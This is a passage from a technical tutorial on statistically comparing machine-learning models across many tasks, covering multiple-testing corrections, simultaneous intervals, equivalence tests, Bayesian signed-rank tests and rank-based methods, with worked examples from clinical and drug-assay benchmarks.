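The Benjamini–Hochberg adjusted p-value for pⱼ, the jth smallest of m p-values, is m × pⱼ/j, or the adjusted value for the next larger p-value if that is lower. This method controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. The more conservative Benjamini–Yekutieli version also multiplies by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 4.8 for 66 tests, and works under any dependence.

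The table gives the adjusted p-values for MEDS-Tab-large on the NWICU tasks.

| Method | Each of the ten rivals it always beats | MEDS-EIC-AR |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0020 | 0.0098 |
| Bonferroni | 0.021 | 0.107 |
| Holm | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Hochberg | 0.0039 | 0.0098 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.0021 | 0.0098 |

### All pairs of models

Ten tasks are enough to compare one model with 11 rivals, but not to compare all 12 models with one another by Holm's method. The smallest p-value is 2/1,024, and multiplying it by 66 gives 0.13. Nothing can be significant, even if one model's AUC is far higher on every task. The fewest tasks that allow any significant result depend on the number of comparisons:

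| Comparisons | Fewest tasks for p < 0.05 after Bonferroni or Holm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 11 (one model against 11 rivals) | 9 |
| 36 (all pairs of nine models) | 11 |
| 66 (all pairs of 12 models) | 12 |

*Shaffer's method* refines Holm's by using the fact that the null hypotheses for pairs of models constrain each other. If models A and B differ, a third model C cannot be equal to both, so once the test of A against B is significant, at most one of the other two null hypotheses can be true. Shaffer's method therefore goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the largest number of null hypotheses that could still be true, while Holm's multiplies by the number not yet rejected. With three models and p-values of 0.010, 0.030 and 0.040, Holm multiplies by 3, 2 and 1, and only the first comparison is significant at the 0.05 level, because the second comes to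 0.060. Shaffer multiplies by 3, 1 and 1, and all three are significant.

The *Bergmann–Hommel method* goes further and lists every way of grouping the models so that those in the same group perform equally well. Each grouping, if correct, makes a particular set of null hypotheses true. The method rejects a null hypothesis only if every such set containing it has at least one p-value no greater than α divided by the number of hypotheses in the set. There are five groupings for three models, about 4.2 million for 12 and about 52 trillion for 20, so the method suits comparisons of few models.

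These refinements apply most cleanly to hypotheses about means, because if A and B have equal mean AUCs, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. The same inference does not hold for the Wilcoxon null hypothesis.

Neither refinement helps with 12 models and ten tasks, because both still divide by 66 at the first step, but the Benjamini–Hochberg method does. In 34 of the 66 NWICU pairs, one model wins all ten tasks, so the adjusted p-value for those pairs is 66 × 0.0020/34, or 0.0038. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version gives 0.018.

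With thousands of tasks, the correction rarely changes a conclusion. Suppose the per-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.02 over 2,000 independent tasks, so the standard error of the mean gain is 0.00045. A mean gain of 0.002 then has a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is still only 0.0005 after a Bonferroni correction for 66 comparisons. For 11 comparisons, even Bonferroni changes whether a gain is significant at the 0.05 level only for mean gains between about 0.0009 and 0.0013.

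### What counts as the family

Holm's method controls the error rate only within the chosen family of tests, so the result depends on which tests the researchers include. Published studies define the family in very different ways.

*TabOmics* treats the comparisons of one TabOmics configuration with 11 rival models as a family, with a separate family for each metric and set of tasks. *PORTER* does not correct its main comparisons, but it corrects its ablations, which remove or replace one part of the model, in families of up to three comparisons for each evaluation setting. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* compares all 36 pairs of nine models and corrects within each of two image datasets. After correction, 20 pairs differ significantly on one dataset and 23 on the other.

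The choice hardly matters for *PORTER*. One of its main comparisons has a p-value of 0.942 and the others are below 0.001, so multiplying the p-values by three would not change which comparisons are significant.

The closest result in *TabOmics*, its win over TabPFN-3.5 with a corrected p-value of 0.034, depends on the choice of correction and family. The other ten p-values in the family are below 0.001, so Holm multiplied this largest one by 1, and 0.034 is also the uncorrected p-value. Bonferroni would have given 0.37. *TabOmics* also tests a version that makes a single prediction per task, instead of averaging eight, against the same 11 rivals. If both versions formed one family of 22, 0.034 would be the second-largest p-value, and Holm would double it to 0.068.

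Splitting results by metric and by benchmark also creates more chances for a significant result. For this same pair of models, the paper reports p-values of 0.034 for AUC on all tasks, 0.052, 0.092 and 0.898 for AUC on the three separate benchmarks, and 0.365 for accuracy. Each test belongs to a different family, so the correction does not account for there being five of them. The 0.034 is the natural main result because it comes from the broadest test, but the other four tests support it only weakly.

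A reasonable rule is to correct tests together, as one family, if any one of them could support the same main claim. If a paper would claim an improvement after finding a gain in either AUC or average precision, both tests belong in the family. A subgroup analysis that only describes where a gain occurs can have its own family. Another common solution is to name one primary comparison in advance, which needs no correction, and label the rest exploratory.

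Some claims need no correction, however many tests they involve. Suppose researchers will announce that their new model beats all 11 rivals only if all 11 tests are significant at the 5% level. If at least one rival is really as good, a false announcement requires a false positive against that rival, which has at most a 5% chance. Hemerik gives a similar example from equivalence testing, where researchers conclude that two means are close only if one test shows that the difference is not too low and another shows that it is not too high. This reasoning applies only if the researchers name the model in advance. If they instead pick whichever of the 12 models came top, any of the 11 that are not truly the best could be falsely announced as the best, so they need a correction.

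### Testing every task separately

The tests so far have each summarised per-task differences across tasks. Finding which tasks the models differ on requires a separate test for each task, using DeLong's method or the patient bootstrap, so the family of tests grows with the number of tasks. At an uncorrected 5% level, two equally good models would differ significantly by chance on about 87 of 1,741 endpoints, roughly 44 in each direction.

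The Bonferroni correction is usually too strict here. With 1,741 tests, it requires a difference of about 4.2 standard errors instead of two. Detecting an AUC gap of 0.01, at an AUC of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.9, then takes about 2,500 positives rather than 570. The usual approach is to control the false discovery rate, because a user with a list of hundreds of diseases can usually tolerate a few errors.

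As a constructed example, take 1,000 independent tasks. On 800 the models are equally good, and on 200 the new model has a true gain of three standard errors. The expected results are:

| Method | Threshold for p | False positives | Real gains found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 40 | 170 of 200 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.0063 | 5 | 121 of 200 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00005 | 0.04 | 29 of 200 |

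The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold depends on the data. If more tasks had real gains, it would be more lenient.

The gains found significant by any of these methods are overestimated on average, and more so when the method is stricter. A task with a true gain of three standard errors passes the Bonferroni threshold only if its estimate happens to exceed about 4.1 standard errors. The 29 gains that pass are overestimated by about 50% on average, and the 121 found by Benjamini–Hochberg by about 20%.

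Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, measured how much the AUC for disease prediction fell when they altered one small patch of each test X-ray, for instance by blurring it. Three datasets, three diseases and nine kinds of alteration gave 81 tests for each of five image networks. They corrected these tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, treating each network's 81 tests as one family. The networks had 0, 0, 2, 3 and 7 significant results. Without a correction, about four of each 81 tests would be significant by chance if the alterations had no effect.

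In the same study, a family of 15 tests compared two ways of summarising the image around a lesion. All 15 were significant, with p-values of at most 0.0013 both before and after correction. The maximum did not change because the method multiplies the largest p-value by m/m = 1. When nearly every test in a family is significant, the method barely changes the larger p-values.

A resampling test needs enough rounds for its smallest possible p-value to remain significant after correction. A permutation test with 5,000 rounds cannot give a p-value below about 0.0002. Bonferroni correction for 1,741 tests raises that to 0.35, so no endpoint could be significant. At least 35,000 rounds would be necessary here. Similarly, a two-sided bootstrap p-value from 1,000 resamples is at least about 0.002, which becomes 0.07 after correction for 36 pairs. The retinal study avoids this problem by using 5,000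 resamples.

### Using the correlation between models

Holm's method is strict enough to control the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests. When the comparisons are positively correlated, as they often are, it is stricter than necessary. *On Asymptotic Behaviors of Stepwise Multiple Testing Procedures* (2022) proves that for positively correlated normal test statistics with bounded means, Holm's family-wise error rate falls to zero as the number of tests grows. The true error rate can therefore be far below the chosen 5%.

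A *max-statistic* method instead measures the dependence between comparisons. It recomputes all the test statistics many times, on resampled data or data with flipped signs, and records only the largest statistic each time. The adjusted p-value of a comparison is the share of rounds in which the largest statistic is at least as extreme as that comparison's observed statistic. If the statistics of several comparisons rise and fall together, the largest is not much more extreme than any single one, and the correction is mild.

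The NWICU example is small enough to work out exactly. Each round flips the signs of whole tasks, using the same flips in all 11 columns of differences between MEDS-Tab-large and its rivals, which gives 1,024 possible patterns. A rival that loses on every task reaches the most extreme possible rank sum under only two patterns, one with no flips and one that flips every task. MEDS-EIC-AR, which wins two tasks, reaches that rank sum under two others, one that flips only those two tasks and one that flips only the tasks it loses. The largest statistic is therefore as extreme as possible in 4 of the 1,024 patterns, so the adjusted p-value for the ten rivals that lose every task is 0.0039, compared with 0.021 from Holm.

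The method can then drop those ten columns and test MEDS-EIC-AR by itself, as Holm's method does, which gives a p-value of 0.0098. Over all 66 pairs, the 34 in which one model wins every task get an adjusted p-value of 46/1,024, or 0.045. This is just significant, whereas no pair could be significant under Holm's method with ten tasks.

This method requires a stronger assumption than a single comparison, which only requires the differences to be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. Here all the true null columns must be jointly symmetric, meaning that reversing all their signs at once on a task would give an equally likely result. This can fail if, for example, MEDS-Tab-large occasionally does very badly on a task and so loses to every model it is compared with. Resampling tasks with replacement avoids the assumption but needs far more than ten tasks.

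Max-statistic methods also help when researchers use the test data to choose the best of several models. In *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, Rink and Brannath (2023) compute a lower confidence bound for each model's accuracy or AUC that remains valid for whichever model they choose. They resample the test cases and recompute every model's performance on each sample. Because some models' estimates may vary much more than others', they convert each value to its percentile among that model's own replicates, then take the highest percentile across models in each sample. The distribution of these maxima determines how far to lower each bound to account for the selection.

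In simulations for the AUC with 400 or 600 cases, a quarter of them held out for the final evaluation, the bounds reached the intended coverage. Including several promising models in the final evaluation also led to better final models than the usual practice of evaluating only one, especially with little data. The bounds apply to a model's own performance, so a study should resample the differences to get a bound on one model's gain over another.

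### Intervals that match the p-values

Many papers, including the retinal study with its 36 pairs, print corrected p-values beside uncorrected 95% intervals. Each uncorrected interval has a 5% chance of missing the true difference, so about two of the 36 will miss on average. The interval can also disagree with the corrected p-value. For a difference of 2.5 standard errors, the uncorrected interval excludes zero, but a Bonferroni correction for 36 pairs raises the p-value from 0.012 to 0.45.

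*Simultaneous intervals* are constructed so that, in 95% of studies, every interval in the set contains its true value. The simplest method gives each of m intervals a level of 1 − 0.05/m, which is about 99.86% for 36 pairs. The table shows how many standard errors each interval extends on either side of its estimate when there are many tasks. The last column is for models with independent errors of equal size, for which the exact answer is known.

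| Family | Bonferroni | Allowing for shared models |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| One model against 11 rivals | 2.84 | 2.74 |
| All pairs of nine models | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| All pairs of 12 models | 3.37 | 3.27 |

In the retinal study, the difference in AUC between two versions of the DINOv2 network on the external dataset is 0.013, with an ordinary interval of −0.024 to 0.049. A Bonferroni correction for 36 pairs widens the interval to about −0.047 to 0.072. Both intervals include zero, so it is unclear which version is better, but only the ordinary interval rules out a loss of 0.03.

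Independent errors are a pessimistic case for the last column. Several versions of one network tend to make similar errors, and a max-statistic bootstrap then gives narrower intervals:

1. For each comparison, calculate the mean gain and its standard error.
2. Resample tasks, patients or both, using the same draw for every model.
3. In each round, measure how far each replicate of the mean gain lies from the observed one, in units of that round's standard error, and record the largest distance across comparisons.
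4. Let c be the 95th percentile of these largest distances. Each interval is the mean gain plus or minus c standard errors.

The retinal study already used the same resampled images for all nine models, so doing this would take little extra computation. With about ten tasks, the standard errors vary too much between rounds for this kind of task bootstrap, so Bonferroni intervals based on the t-distribution are safer.

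Even simultaneous intervals can lead to a different conclusion from Holm's p-values. For MEDS-Tab-large against MEDS-EIC-AR on NWICU, the ordinary t-interval for the mean gain is 0.005 to 0.036, and the t-test gives a p-value of 0.014. This is the largest of the 11 p-values and Holm's method leaves it unchanged, so the gain is significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni interval for 11 comparisons is −0.005 to 0.046, which includes zero. Holm's method tests this comparison at the full 5% level because it has already rejected the other ten null hypotheses, while the Bonferroni interval divides the error equally among all 11. A paper can report both if it labels the intervals as simultaneous or not and identifies the family of comparisons.

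### Errors that no correction repairs

Holm's method allows the tests to depend on one another, but it requires valid p-values, and correlation between the tasks within a test makes them invalid. In the earlier example of 2,000 weakly correlated tasks, a 5% Wilcoxon test gave a false positive about two-thirds of the time, and dividing the 5% by 66 lowers this only to about 45%. Researchers should therefore account for the correlation before adjusting for the number of comparisons.

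A second problem is choosing the tasks after seeing the results. The minimum number of positives, the weights and the rule for merging similar diagnoses can each change a p-value. A researcher who tries five versions of the task list and reports the best has made five comparisons, but the correction covers only one. If the versions were independent, the chance of a false positive would be 23% instead of 5%. The chance is lower when the lists overlap, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what the researcher tried. Dropping tasks on which neither model does well on the test set has a similar effect, because luck on the test set then affects which tasks stay.

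Unreported models have the same effect and are even harder to detect. The best of 20 equally good variants will appear better than it is by about 1.9 standard errors on average, if their errors are independent, and correcting for the two or three models in the final table does nothing about the other 17 or 18. One solution is to choose among variants on separate data. *TabOmics* selected its training recipe this way, using synthetic tables and development datasets that it left out of the results. Its first run on the benchmark revealed a fault with extreme values in very wide tables. The researchers diagnosed and fixed the fault using datasets that they excluded from the final results, then ran the benchmark again. They reported that the mean AUC changed by only about 0.0001 without the fix, so the fix did not produce the model's lead. When separate data are not available, the next best solution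 is to include in the family every variant that the researchers tested.

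## Gains that are significant but small

With enough tasks, a gain can survive every correction and still be too small to matter. For the paired t-test, the statistic is

t = (mean gain / s) × √N

where s is the standard deviation of the per-task differences and N is the number of tasks. The part in brackets measures the size of the gain relative to its variation between tasks, and √N measures only how many tasks there are. Four times as many tasks double t, and the Wilcoxon z grows in the same way.

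Benavoli and colleagues argue that no two classifiers are ever exactly equal, so a researcher with enough data can reject almost any null hypothesis of no difference. On a hepatitis dataset, naive Bayes and AODE differ in accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The p-value falls from 0.077 with 15 of the 100 cross-validation results to 0.048 with all 100.

### Deep learning on 1,310 drug assays

Mayr, Klambauer and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale comparison of machine learning methods for drug target prediction on ChEMBL*, compared deep learning with older methods on 1,310 assays and 456,331 compounds. They thought that earlier studies had covered too few assays, and that many had tested models on close chemical relatives of the training compounds. They therefore grouped similar compounds into clusters and divided whole clusters among three folds. They also tuned every method without using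 the test fold. A method's score on an assay is its average AUC over the three folds. These are the means over all assays for three of the methods and three ways of describing a compound:

| Description of the compound | Neural network | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECFP6 (small substructures found in the molecule) | 0.724 | 0.715 | 0.679 |
| ECFP6 plus substructures linked to toxicity | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.711 |
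| Fixed lists of substructures and similar features | 0.743 | 0.704 | 0.701 |

The AUCs vary far more between assays than between methods, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 in every cell. Mayr and colleagues concluded that deep learning methods "significantly outperform all competing methods". They report one-sided Wilcoxon p-values for the neural network with ECFP6 of 2 × 10⁻⁷ against the support vector machine (SVM) and 8 × 10⁻⁸⁸ against the random forest.

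The p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷ is for a mean AUC gain of 0.009. It corresponds to a z of about 5.1 and a rank-biserial correlation of only about 0.16, where 1 would mean that the network wins every assay. With the same distribution of differences, the p-value would be about 0.08 on 100 assays and about 2 × 10⁻²³ on 5,000. If the differences are roughly normal and independent, the p-value also implies a standard deviation of about 0.06, seven times the mean gain.

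### The reanalysis

Robinson and colleagues reanalysed the ECFP6 results and disputed the conclusion. They mainly objected that the Wilcoxon test does not account for how noisy each assay is. On one small assay, with 30 to 35 test compounds per fold and nearly all of them active, the SVM had a mean AUC of 0.67 and the network 0.57. One fold had a single inactive compound, and the 95% interval for its AUC ran from 0 to 1. On a large assay, with 19,000 to 25,000 test compounds per fold, the SVM had the higher AUC in all three folds and averaged 0.929 against the network's 0.900. The large assay is much better evidence, but the Wilcoxon test ranks the small one higher because its gap is larger.

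The benchmark included such folds because it required only one active and one inactive compound per fold. In 165 of the 1,310 assays, at least one test fold was 90% active or more. In one assay, the network scored 0.69 on a fold of 36 compounds and 0.00 on a fold of three, and the two scores counted equally in its average.

Robinson and colleagues preferred to divide each gap by the standard deviation across folds, which gives an effect size of 0.55 for the small assay and 4.40 for the large one. This effect size is a better guide to how trustworthy a gap is than to whether the gap matters. Larger test folds reduce the standard deviation, so a trivial gap can have a large effect size on a big enough assay.

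They also replaced the Wilcoxon test with a sign test, because a chemist mainly wants to know which method will do better on the next assay. The 95% interval for the network's win rate against the SVM was 50.1% to 56.4%, so someone who always used the network would have the worse method almost half the time. Among eight methods, the network and the SVM each came first on 24.6% of test folds, and every other method came first on at least 5%. On assays with more than 1,000 test compounds, the SVM beat the network 62.5% of the time.

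Robinson and colleagues are right that the p-value makes the network's advantage over the SVM look much larger than it is. Even their win-rate interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the assays as independent, although the average compound appears in about ten of them. The lower end is so close to 50% that accounting for almost any correlation between assays would make the interval include 50%.

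But the reanalysis covered only ECFP6. If each method uses the description that suits it best, the network leads the SVM by 0.021 instead of 0.009. The win rate also understates a real advantage when many assays are tiny, because noise makes the winner of a tiny assay closer to random. The random forest trails the network by 0.045 on ECFP6, which is not trivial. Three months after the reanalysis, Sturm, Mayr and colleagues (2020) found in *Industry-scale application and evaluation of deep learning for drug target prediction* that deep learning again did better than other methods on pharmaceutical companies' own data.

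Robinson and colleagues also recommended reporting the area under the precision-recall curve alongside the AUC, because chemists usually test only the compounds at the top of the list. They simulated two classifiers on 100 active and 10,000 inactive compounds. Given the distributions they used, the AUCs should be 0.921 and 0.924. But if a chemist tests every compound that scores above 0.7, the first classifier finds 16 of the actives and the second finds 66, each along with about 14 inactive compounds.

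### Assay benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks rely less on one p-value across all assays. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) compares each pair of models separately on each of 26 endpoints, using 1,000 resamples of the test predictions and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It also splits the compounds into folds in three ways, from random to chemically distinct. Classical machine learning, the oldest of the four model families compared, scored best in 47.4% of the endpoint-split combinations.

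*TopU-LBVS* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) holds constant the composition of the test sets, which varied widely in the 2018 benchmark. Each of its 93 protein targets has 40 inactive compounds for every active one, chosen to resemble the actives. The main measure is the enrichment factor in the top 1% of the ranking, the number of actives found there divided by the number expected by chance. With 40 inactives per active, a chemist who tests 41 of 4,100 compounds would expect to find one active by chance. At the paper's average enrichment factors, testing the top 41 would find about 9.2 with a random forest on substructure fingerprints, 7.4 with D-MPNN, a widely used neural network, and 4.5 with the best simple graph network.

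The choice of inactive compounds matters more than the choice of model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the look-alikes with random inactive compounds on seven of the targets and kept everything else the same, the average enrichment over ten models rose from 5.5 to 21.2.

Another approach is to train each model several times and test for differences within each assay. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*, a 2026 review, describes a protocol by Ash and colleagues that runs five-fold cross-validation five times and applies a paired test to the 25 results. The review warns that a significant difference may not be useful in practice. The 25 results also share training data, which is the problem Zeng and colleagues found in biomedical studies. By the formula for correlated folds, a plain paired t-test would find a significant difference between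 two equally good methods about 45% of the time.

### What a gain means to a user

A gain of 0.001 in AUC means that the model correctly orders one more positive-negative pair in every thousand. The ChEMBL gap of 0.009 is nine more pairs per thousand. In a library with 10,000 inactive compounds, the network would rank an average of about 2,760 of them above each active, and the SVM about 2,850. This difference doesn't help a chemist who can test only 100 compounds, unless the improvement is concentrated at the top of the list.

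When Mayr and colleagues assigned compounds to folds at random instead of by cluster, the network's mean AUC rose by about 0.02, twice its lead over the SVM.

Another way to judge the size of a gain is to compare it with the spread between training runs of the same model. If five runs of a network have mean AUCs of 0.840, 0.841, 0.842, 0.843 and 0.844, their standard deviation is 0.0016, and two runs typically differ by about 0.002. A user who trains the network once would not notice a gain of 0.001 from a new design. The Wilcoxon test is also worth running on two runs of the same model. If one network predicts thousands of tasks, a lucky run can improve many of them together, and the test can give a tiny p-value even though the design is the same.

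Exceeding the spread between runs is only a minimum requirement. A method with no randomness in its training has no spread, so any gain over it would pass. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026), which uses five runs per experiment on fixed splits, also notes that this spread does not measure the uncertainty over other test compounds.

**Sensitivity.** Many users can tolerate only a certain number of false alarms, so they care about sensitivity, the share of positives caught, at a fixed false-positive rate. If scores follow the binormal model, an AUC gain converts to sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate as follows:

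| Starting AUC | Starting sensitivity | After a gain of 0.001 | After a gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32.5% | 32.7% | 34.3% |
| 0.90 | 56.7% | 57.0% | 59.9% |

Under the binormal model, raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.801 catches about two more of every 1,000 positives, but real scores can be very different from that model. The two simulated classifiers of Robinson and colleagues differ by 0.003 in AUC, but at a 5% false-positive rate the first should catch about 64% of the actives and the second about 82%. Researchers who have the predictions should therefore measure the sensitivity directly.

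**Net benefit.** Decision-curve analysis also weighs the false alarms. The user chooses a threshold probability, pₜ, the lowest risk at which they would act. A doctor who would act at a risk of 10% is accepting nine false alarms to catch one case. For n patients, the net benefit is:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

Suppose 10% of patients develop the outcome, pₜ is 10%, the predicted risks are accurate and the scores follow the binormal model. With an AUC of 0.80, the model flags 72.4% of the patients who develop the outcome and 27.6% of the others, and the net benefit is 0.0448. With an AUC of 0.81, the net benefit is 0.0465. This increase is equivalent to catching 1.7 more cases per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. An AUC gain of 0.001 is equivalent to catching one more case per 6,000 patients.

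A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, because doctors disagree about when to act. Calculating net benefit requires accurate risks, whereas the AUC requires only a good ranking. Each disease also needs its own range of thresholds, so decision curves suit a few important diseases better than 1,741 endpoints.

### Practical thresholds and equivalence tests

A *practical threshold*, δ, is the smallest AUC gain that would matter to a user, chosen before seeing the results. The simplest way to use it is to compare the 95% interval for the mean gain with both zero and δ.

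For the network and the SVM with ECFP6, the p-value implies an interval of roughly 0.005 to 0.013 for the AUC gain, if the assays are independent. The whole interval is above zero, so the gain is real, but whether it is large enough depends on the smallest gain that matters. If that threshold is 0.003, the whole interval is above it and the gain matters. If it is 0.02, the whole interval is below it and the gain is too small. If it is 0.01, the threshold falls inside the interval and the study cannot determine whether the gain is large enough.

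The *two one-sided tests* procedure checks whether two models are equivalent, meaning that the true mean gain lies between −δ and δ. One test tries to reject the hypothesis that the gain is −δ or lower, and the other that it is δ or higher:

t₁ = (mean + δ) / SE  and  t₂ = (δ − mean) / SE

Researchers can claim equivalence at the 5% level if both tests are significant. Neither p-value needs correction, because the claim requires both tests to be significant. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval for the mean gain lies entirely between −δ and δ.

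For example, MEDS-Tab-large and MOTOR have the same mean AUC on the ten generated MIMIC-IV tasks of Pollet and McDermott, and the standard error of the difference is 0.0014. With δ = 0.005, t₁ and t₂ are both about 3.5, with p-values of about 0.003. The two models are therefore equivalent on average for tasks of this kind.

A non-significant result is not evidence of equivalence. The Wilcoxon p-value is 0.77 for MEDS-Tab-large and MOTOR, and also for ICU-XGBoost and MOTOR-LP on the expert-written tasks. For the second pair, the 90% interval runs from −0.040 to 0.034 and the larger p-value of the two one-sided tests is 0.46, so the tests do not show equivalence. Even if the true mean difference for this pair were exactly zero, showing equivalence within 0.005 would take more than 440 tasks.

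*Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (2025), which introduced the molecular model CheMeleon, trains each model several times per dataset and counts every model that does not differ significantly from the best as a winner. A weakness of counting joint winners this way is that more models win on datasets where results vary a lot between runs.

Correlation between tasks can also produce false claims of equivalence. It makes the calculated standard error too small, so the 90% interval fits between −δ and δ too often.

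### The Bayesian signed-rank test

A p-value does not give the probability that one model is better by a useful amount, which is what most researchers want to know. Benavoli and colleagues calculate this with a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test and a *region of practical equivalence*, which for accuracy they set at plus or minus one percentage point. The steps are:

1. Give every dataset a random weight, with the weights adding up to 1. An imaginary dataset with a difference of zero also gets a weight, half as large on average, which represents the prior belief.
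2. Imagine drawing two datasets according to these weights and averaging their differences. Calculate the probability that the average falls below the region, inside it or above it.
3. Record which of these three probabilities is largest.
4. Repeat 150,000 times. The share of rounds in which each outcome was the largest is its final probability.

Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes and AODE on 54 datasets, which form 54 × 54 = 2,916 ordered pairs, counting each dataset paired with itself. The average difference in a pair favours AODE by more than one point in 1,686 pairs (58%), is within one point in 1,141 (39%) and favours naive Bayes by more than one point in 89 (3%). AODE would therefore come out ahead if all datasets had equal weight. When the weights are random, it comes out ahead in 90% of rounds, and the region of practical equivalence has the largest probability in the other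 10%. AODE's 90% hardly changed when they moved the imaginary dataset to either extreme.

AODE was more than a point better on only 24 of the 54 datasets, within a point on 27 and more than a point worse on three, so the 90% is not the chance that it will be at least a point better on the next dataset. Benavoli and colleagues also describe a Bayesian sign test, which considers one dataset at a time. On these counts, it gives a probability of about 0.7 that practical equivalence is the most common outcome. The signed-rank version favours AODE because AODE's wins are larger.

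Here are four of their comparisons. Hidden naive Bayes is another refinement of naive Bayes, J48 is a decision tree, and grafting adds branches to a finished tree.

| First and second classifier | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Practically equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, AODE | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| J48, J48 with grafting | < 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
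| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |

The grafted tree differs significantly from the ordinary one, but the two are practically equivalent. Two of the comparisons are not significant, one because AODE and hidden naive Bayes perform almost identically, and the other because naive Bayes and J48 often differ by a lot, but not consistently enough to give a small p-value.

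The Bayesian signed-rank test does not require symmetric differences, but it shares other limits of the Wilcoxon test. It treats the tasks as independent, so correlation makes its probabilities too extreme. It is also based on pairs of tasks, not the mean. In the earlier example of a model that gains 0.02 on 200 diseases and loses 0.002 on 800, the average difference is within plus or minus 0.005 for 64% of pairs. With that range as the region of practical equivalence, the test would give a probability close to 1 that the models are practically equivalent, despite the 200 useful gains.

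The test also doesn't account for how noisy each difference is, an objection Robinson and colleagues raised. Benavoli and colleagues therefore prefer a hierarchical model. It uses the cross-validation results from every dataset to estimate how uncertain each difference is, and it pulls the noisy ones towards the rest. For naive Bayes and AODE, it lowers the probability that AODE is practically better from 0.90 to 0.72.

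### Choosing the threshold

One could object that any practical threshold is arbitrary. Benavoli and colleagues offer little justification for one percentage point beyond calling it reasonable for classification, and accept that other fields may need a different value. Researchers could also choose a threshold that favors their model. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning*, a 2025 comparison of molecular models, treats two models as practically equivalent if the probability that one beats the other is between 35% and 65%. It acknowledges that such a wide region makes ties easier to declare. By this standard, the network and the SVM would be equivalent, because the interval for the network's win rate lies between 50% and 57%.

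A significance test also has a threshold for the size of a gain. It sets δ to zero, so even a gain of 0.00001 can count, though few users would consider that worth having. The 5% significance level is a convention as well. A practical threshold can at least be based on what the model is for. If a hospital wants to catch one more case in every 100 at a 5% false-positive rate, the table of sensitivities implies a threshold of about 0.005 for a model with an AUC of 0.80. The threshold should be higher if the new model needs an extra blood test, and it can be lower if switching costs nothing.

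Researchers can also report the smallest δ at which the models would count as equivalent, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. This δ is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. It is 0.0026 for MEDS-Tab-large versus MOTOR and 0.040 for ICU-XGBoost versus MOTOR-LP.

Two models that are each practically equivalent to a third may not be equivalent to each other, whatever the threshold. In the 2025 comparison, CheMeleon is equivalent to the R-MAT model, and R-MAT is equivalent to the ECFP fingerprint, but CheMeleon is better than ECFP. A company that replaced its model ten times with a cheaper, "equivalent" one, losing 0.004 each time, would lose 0.04 in total. It should compare each new model with the original as well as with the one it replaces.

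## Ranking many models at once

A study of 12 models has 66 pairs, each with its own mean gain, win rate and p-value, but most readers want one ordered list. The simplest list sorts the models by mean AUC. The order of any two models then depends only on their own results, though a few tasks with large differences can decide it. The main alternatives use ranks or count wins between pairs of models. These methods limit the influence of any one task, but adding a third model can change the order of the first two.

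### Average ranks and the critical difference

A model's *average rank* is the mean of its ranks over the tasks, where the model with the highest AUC on a task gets rank 1 and tied models share a rank. Demšar recommended average ranks for comparing more than two classifiers. His example compares four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 datasets as the earlier comparison of two. The table gives the AUCs and ranks for two of the datasets, and the averages over all 14.

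| Version of C4.5 | Lymphography | Iris | Mean AUC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.775 (4) | 0.936 (1) | 0.805 | 3.143 |
| Tuned leaf size | 0.838 (3) | 0.931 (2.5) | 0.820 | 2.000 |
| Tuned pruning | 0.866 (2) | 0.916 (4) | 0.809 | 2.893 |
| Both tuned | 0.875 (1) | 0.931 (2.5) | 0.827 | 1.964 |

Ranks discard the size of the differences. The best and worst AUCs are 0.100 apart on lymphography and 0.020 apart on iris, but both datasets have the same influence on the average ranks.

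The *Friedman test* checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. For k models, N tasks and average ranks Rⱼ, the statistic is:

χ² = 12N / [k(k + 1)] × [Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)² / 4]

If the models were interchangeable, every average rank would be close to (k + 1)/2, and the second bracket would be close to zero. Here χ² is 8.4 × (26.105 − 25) = 9.28, and with k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.026. Demšar prefers a less conservative version by Iman and Davenport:

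F = (N − 1)χ² / [N(k − 1) − χ²]

This gives 3.69 and a p-value of about 0.02. Either way, the four versions are not all equally good.

The *Nemenyi test* looks for the pairs that differ. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one *critical difference* apart:

CD = q × √[k(k + 1) / (6N)]

The multiplier q, which accounts for the number of pairs, is 2.569 for four models at the 5% level. This gives a critical difference of 1.25, but the largest gap in the table is 1.18, so no pair differs significantly even though the Friedman test was significant. At the 10% level, q is 2.291 and the critical difference is 1.12, so the default version is significantly worse than the version with tuned leaf size and the version with both settings tuned.

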